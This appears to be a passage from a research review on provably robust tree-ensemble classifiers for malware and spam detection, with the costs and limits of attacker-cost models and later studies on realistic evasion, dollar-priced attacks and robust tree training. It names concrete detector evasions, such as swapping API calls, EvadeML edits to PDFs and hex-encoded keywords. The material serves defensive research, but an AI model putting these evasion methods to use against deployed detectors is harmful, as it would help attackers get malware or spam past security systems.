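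An integer program searches for violations. It encodes the tests like the exact attack on tree ensembles from Chen's previous project. That attack starts from a known input, but here both x and x′ are unknown. The constraints require x′ to have at least as many workers as x, match x on WebAssembly and have a lower score. Because the rules contain a finite number of thresholds, possible pages fall into a finite number of cases. If the solver finds that none satisfies the constraints, the property holds for every input.

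In the example, the solver finds a violating pair, such as pages with four and eight workers. The algorithm turns the pair into a new constraint that the second rule must not add more than the third. The constraint removes every violation involving those two rules, whatever the number of workers.

The algorithm then retrains the classifier under the constraint by gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments that reduce the error. A test such as "fewer than 8 workers" switches abruptly between true and false, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow, so the algorithm trains a smoothed model in which each test changes gradually. After training, both WebAssembly rules might add 0.7. The solver then checks the original rules with their abrupt tests, so the smoothing cannot introduce an error into the proof.

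The algorithm repeats these steps until the solver finds no violating pair. It then adds another tree, which can make the classifier more accurate but can also create new violations, and the search starts again. The process may fail to produce a classifier with the required properties, but any classifier it returns has passed the check, so its properties are proved.

### What the properties cost

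Chen and her co-authors tested the method on cryptojacking websites, Twitter spam accounts and the Twitter spam links from the cost-aware project. The model with all five properties caught 81.6% of the spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for ordinary gradient boosted trees, so it missed about two-fifths more of them. Its false positive rate was 2.4%, compared with 2.3% for the ordinary trees.

A model with the high-confidence property, which limits the influence of low-cost features, caught 97.6% of spam links, while a model trained without those features caught 79.9%. However, an attacker gains nothing by changing any number of low-cost features if the model does not use them, whereas the high-confidence property covers changes to one such feature at a time, and only for links that the model rates at least 98% likely to be malicious. The 97.6% also includes links rated below that threshold.

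For monotonicity alone, XGBoost, a widely used library for gradient boosted trees, did better on both Twitter tasks. Its specialised method enforces monotonicity while building each tree by limiting the values that each branch may predict. The search for violating pairs is therefore worth running mainly for other properties and for combinations of properties.

Median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and 3 days for spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees. Malware detectors need regular retraining, which is hard to schedule when training takes days and may fail. The paper reports no combined model for spam links, so it does not show that the method can enforce all the properties together on that task.

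### How much the constants guarantee

The usefulness of a stability proof depends on its constant, which limits how much the classifier's score can shift when one feature changes. For Twitter spam accounts, the constant was 8. Under the sigmoid function, a score of 4 corresponds to a 98.2% probability of being malicious, and a score of −4 to 1.8%. A classifier that meets this guarantee could therefore still switch from almost certain that an account is malicious to almost certain that it is benign when one feature changes.

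The high-confidence property rules out that swing, but its 98% threshold corresponds to a score of 3.89, so an account that scores 3.8 could still fall to −4.2 without violating either property. One simple way to satisfy the high-confidence property is to ensure that no low-cost feature can lower any score by more than 3.89. Any model built that way is also stable at 8 and doesn't need a separate stability proof.

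The constant for cryptojacking was far stricter and had a different side effect. Changing any one of the classifier's seven features can move the score by at most 0.1, so no two scores can differ by more than 0.7. If the classifier labels any site benign, that site's score is below zero, so every other score must be below 0.7, or a probability of about 67%. No site can then reach 98%, so the combined model satisfies the high-confidence property only because the property never applies. The model can still be accurate, since any score of zero or above counts as malicious, but its protection has to come from the other properties.

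### From features to real attacks

All these proofs concern feature values, while attackers change programs, accounts and websites. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a malware author who replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. The program does the same work but makes fewer CreateFile calls, so monotonicity in that count does not prevent this evasion. Counting calls to both functions together would prevent it. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be expressed as a monotonic one by transforming its features in the right way, but their guarantee depends on keeping the analysis of attackers' abilities up to date.

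Herzog and colleagues likewise guarantee robustness only against added content, not against removal or obfuscation, which attackers can also carry out. Wrong or outdated cost labels are as much of a risk here as in the cost-aware project. If short Twitter names became cheap, spammers could buy them to evade the classifier without violating any proved property.

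## Tests of the case for attacker costs by other researchers, 2019 to 2026

Chen's experiments did not settle whether protection based on attacker costs beats a uniform bound, because the ranking she used to train her tree ensembles also set the costs in her tests. Other researchers have studied the question using attacks on working malware, prices in dollars, and new ways to train and check tree ensembles. None of them compared their methods with her tree training or her logic ensembles, so their results tell us more about the general argument than about her particular models.

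### Attacks that have to produce working malware

Most hardening happens in feature space. A simulated attacker edits the list of numbers that describes a file, incurs a penalty for the size of the change, and never has to produce a working file. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether this hardening protects PDF malware detectors from attacks that modify real files. They presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019.

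Their main attack was EvadeML, an evolutionary search that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs. Chen ran a similar search against her own detector. The team hardened each detector in rounds by attacking it, adding the evasive examples to the training data and retraining. They trained one version of each detector against EvadeML and another against a feature-space attack with a penalty on the squared distance moved. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

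| Detector | Features | Not hardened | Hardened with EvadeML | Hardened in feature space | Feature space, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 structural paths | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 961 structural paths | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numeric | 135 content and metadata features | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | The same 135 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

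Feature-space hardening fell well short on the two detectors that, like Chen's PDF detector, use a file's structure. It worked on both detectors that use content, one of which EvadeML could not evade even before hardening. The choice of features therefore mattered at least as much as the realism of the simulated attacker.

The last column shows the effect of conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware. One example is the path in a PDF that runs JavaScript when the document opens. Tong and colleagues' algorithm found eight of them in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. They then barred the simulated attacker from changing these features and otherwise left the distance model unchanged. In Chen's terms, this gives a few features an unlimited cost and all the others the same finite cost. Correcting fewer than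 1% of the features closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. This strongly supports the view that a defender gains by modelling what attackers can practically change.

Training against a general model of the attacker, corrected with a few facts about malware, protected detectors against attacks not used in training more reliably than training on one realistic attack did. When the team attacked the same detectors with MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, most of the versions hardened with EvadeML dropped to 0% robustness, while the versions trained with conserved features stayed at 100%. Another attack wrote key PDF terms in hexadecimal codes that PDFRate's feature extractor did not recognise. It always defeated a classifier that used only conserved features, but the full yes-or-no model trained with those features fixed still caught 98% of the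 files.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, extended the question beyond PDFs and found that the answer depended on the domain. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), they trained neural networks against PGD, a standard norm-bounded attack. None of PGD's examples obeyed the basic rules of network traffic, such as minimum packet sizes, but training on them raised robust accuracy against a realistic attack from 0%, 71% and 85% on three datasets to 100% on all three. Training on the realistic attack worked equally well but harmed ordinary performance more. On one dataset, AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.719 with realistic training and only to 0.788 with PGD.

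For Windows malware, by contrast, retraining on unrealistic examples barely helped. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters program files and checks that they still run. An ordinary random forest correctly labelled 76.3% of AIMED's examples. Retraining on unrealistic examples from PGD raised this to only 76.8%, and increasing their number from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help. Retraining on AIMED's own examples raised it to 95.2%. Results for text classifiers fell in between. For offensive tweets, training on misspelled words raised robust accuracy against synonym replacement from 11.6% to 19.2%, while training on synonyms raised it to 43.2%.

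Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the changes. In the botnet data, both attacks changed the features in nearly the same direction and relied most on the number of bytes sent from one network port. In the malware data, the directions had little in common. AIMED's realistic changes were also far larger than PGD's unrealistic ones, so the malware test did not isolate the effect of realism. PGD also needs gradients, which a random forest lacks, so the team had to generate PGD's examples on a separate neural network. The forest trained on AIMED was tested only against AIMED, and the same kind of test had made Tong's EvadeML-hardened detectors look more robust than they were.

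The malware test also included a third attack, MoEvA2, which obeyed known rules about which feature values are valid, yet training on it left robust accuracy at 75.8%. Ruling out impossible feature values was not enough. A useful model of the attacker also has to capture which changes are easy and how far they can go, which Chen's cost categories try to describe.

Training on realistic attacks is slow. AIMED took 45 seconds per example, more than 20,000 times as long as PGD. *REPLICANT* (2026) suggests that variety matters as well as realism. Malware detectors hardened with the varied evasions that an attack program produced while learning resisted an unfamiliar attacker better than detectors hardened with evasions optimised one file at a time. Training on the varied evasions lowered F1 scores in the first test month by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 points for the individually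 optimised ones.

### Costs and profits in dollars

Chen proposed judging a defence by how much harder it makes an attack, and research on deployed systems has moved toward the same standard. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that Gmail's malware classifier depended partly on a single neural network, which an attacker could fool by changing a few bytes of a file. A fairly simple defence made it 75% more robust. The paper recommends evaluating defences by how far they "raise the bar" in practice, although it measures this in technical terms.

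Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measured it in money. They give the attacker a budget ε and add up the price of every change:

c(x, x′) = Σ c_j(x_j, x′_j) ≤ ε.

They also count what a successful attack is worth. If evading detection with item x earns the attacker g(x), the profit is g(x) − c(x, x′). An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ will spend up to g(x) − τ, and so will spend more on a fraudulent payment of $2,000 than on one of $200. Chen's models have no such term and protect every spam link equally.

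The three datasets covered about 3,400 Twitter accounts, 600,000 card payments and 300,000 home loan applications. For payments, the team priced a change of device at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and, based on criminal market prices, a different type of card at $20. For Twitter, they valued each follower at $1. With $1,000 to spend per Twitter account, an attacker could evade three undefended models on an average of 80% of the accounts, but could do so without losing money on only 22%, so a defender who ignored profit would greatly overestimate the threat. On payments, however, 56% of attacks at least broke even, compared with 68% for an attacker with unlimited money.

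The simplest defence blanked out every feature the attacker could change. On the Twitter data this reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, which left little room for a more complex defence to do better. By contrast, Chen had found that dropping low-cost features greatly reduced detection of spam links. Accuracy also fell more in Kireev's other datasets, from 75.5% to 68.5% for payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% for loans.

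On those two datasets, the team trained neural networks against attackers with a fixed budget, which worked until attackers spent more than the defender had assumed. For payments, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the features worked better. For loans, it did little against attackers who cared about profit, and one model trained for a $4,000 budget increased their profit. Training that accounted for each loan's value did better, and one such model cut attackers' success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy while conceding them a margin of $1 million.

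Kireev and colleagues did not train a norm-bounded model, so their experiments show how much the details of a cost model matter, but not whether cost models work better than norm bounds. They did not run Chen's method either, but they criticise it for limiting each feature separately, because an attacker's budget has to cover all the changes together. Setting each feature's limit at what the whole budget would buy would include every affordable attack, but with 25 features it would also include attacks that cost up to 25 times the budget. The model would lose accuracy by defending against attacks that exceed the budget, which is the fault Chen found in uniform bounds.

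### Faster training and wider checks

Later work on tree ensembles has improved the tools for Chen's approach more than it has tested her argument. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, introduced GROOT, which also accepts a separate limit for each feature and direction. It can let only malicious items move, whereas Chen's Twitter experiments let benign ones move too. GROOT also replaces the search for the worst case at each split with a formula. If only malicious items move, the attacker does most damage by sending this many of them to the left:

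x = (L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀).

L and R are the numbers of items that must stay on the left and right, the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for benign and malicious, and I₁ is the number of malicious items that can reach either side. Suppose 30 benign and 5 malicious items are fixed on the left, 10 benign and 5 malicious on the right, and 30 malicious items can move. The formula puts 25 of the movable items on the left, which leaves 5 for the right. The left side then holds 30 items of each kind and the right side 10 of each, so knowing which side an item is on doesn't help identify whether it is malicious. If the result is not a whole number or exceeds the number of movable items, GROOT uses the nearest possible value. The calculation takes the same time however many items can move, while Chen's greedy rule places them one by one.

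On 14 datasets, GROOT's trees were about 21 percentage points more accurate under attack than ordinary trees and about 2 points more accurate than those of Hongge Chen's four-case method. They were roughly as accurate as those of Treant, which models an attacker with a budget and a list of rules, and GROOT trained about a hundred times faster. In the conference version, Vos and Verwer (2021) reported similar advantages for ensembles. But in the 14-dataset comparison of single trees, every feature could move by the same 0.1, so the comparison did not use the flexible limits that make GROOT suitable for attacker costs.

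In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) found that random forests trained with GROOT or Hongge Chen's method gave the best results for their training time. Their six datasets included malware and payment fraud. Treant mostly failed to finish within 48 hours on the three largest datasets. A defender who wants cost-aware trees today would probably start with GROOT, although it has yet to be compared with Yizheng Chen's training on realistic costs.

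Researchers have also kept checking properties across all possible inputs, often to find unfair decisions. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) calls an ensemble sensitive if two inputs that differ only in chosen features can receive scores more than a set amount apart. Such a pair violates Chen's stability property, with protected attributes such as race or age in place of low-cost features. Deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-hard, and finding one does not show how common such pairs are. The paper's tool, XCount, divides the input space into regions where the score is constant and estimates how many of them contain a violation, with a guaranteed limit on the error.

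This would help a defender whose classifier narrowly fails a strict check. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) also loosens the strict requirement, because counterexamples are inevitable whenever a decision boundary depends on a continuous feature. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) introduced resilience, a security notion for tree classifiers, to show the practical value of analyses that do not depend on particular test data. Scale remains a limit, since Naik and colleagues tested ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, while Chen's robust Twitter models had 150 trees up to 24 levels deep. Their tool also only measures violations, whereas Chen's training procedure removes them.

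### Objections to cost models

Critics can object that the costs are guesses and go out of date. Kireev and colleagues concede that their defences rely on strong assumptions about the attacker's costs, budget and gains, and many of their prices are illustrative, such as $1,000 for a forged diploma. They reply that a defender needs only a lower limit on costs, since protection against a cheap attack also covers attackers who pay more for it. But the limit no longer holds if prices fall below it, and even their market prices date from 2022, so a defender would need to collect new ones.

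Chen's global properties are less exposed to this problem than her boxes or Kireev's budgets. Monotonicity depends on which direction of change is cheap, not on the exact price. For example, the requirement that a longer Twitter name never lowers the score stays useful as long as short names cost spammers more than long ones.

Labelling features is a more serious obstacle. Chen's 25 Twitter features required 50 judgements, but a widely used set of Android features contains 545,333 entries, far too many for an expert to rank. An expert's choice of features can also fail. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the JavaScript features that an expert would naturally choose, SL2013 reached 100% robustness but Hidost reached only 53%, less than with no features fixed. Hidost reached 100% when they fixed the features their algorithm selected.

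Herzog and colleagues avoid the labelling by assuming that, for every feature, adding content is easy but removing it may break the malware. Their detector converts each feature's text into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position, so harmless additions cannot weaken signs of malice. A monotonic model then turns these values into a score. The assumption also covers previously unseen features, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in their test period had not appeared in the training year. They tried five families of attacks, all of which added content, and none evaded the detector. Where attackers can also remove content easily, a defender still needs to know which features the removal affects.

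Someone has to choose the size of a norm bound. Gerlach and colleagues write that, as far as they know, earlier researchers chose these sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. They instead pick the size at which attacks defeat an ordinary random forest on about 10% of the inputs it classifies correctly. This makes the choice consistent, but the size then depends on how weak the forest is, not on what attackers can do. The botnet results show that a norm bound can still be a good choice that takes little effort when it happens to push features in the same direction as real attacks. A defender can find out whether it does only by testing against real attacks, which requires some of the knowledge about attackers that the bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

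### Chen's work after 2021

Chen's later work on malware dealt with changes in the data rather than the cost of evasion. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (USENIX Security 2023), she, Ding and Wagner had the classifier select new apps for analysts to label, then retrained it on those apps. The classifier gave priority to apps that did not closely resemble known examples with the same predicted label. This method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method, and lowered the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%.

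Unlike Chen's earlier detectors, the new one has no proved properties. It is a neural network that reads a fixed list of features, and Herzog and colleagues show that added harmless content can outweigh signs of malice in this design. Regular retraining lets a defender respond to new attacks after analysts have seen them, but it doesn't block a class of attacks in advance, as a proved property does. Chen has since worked mainly on large language models and the security of code.
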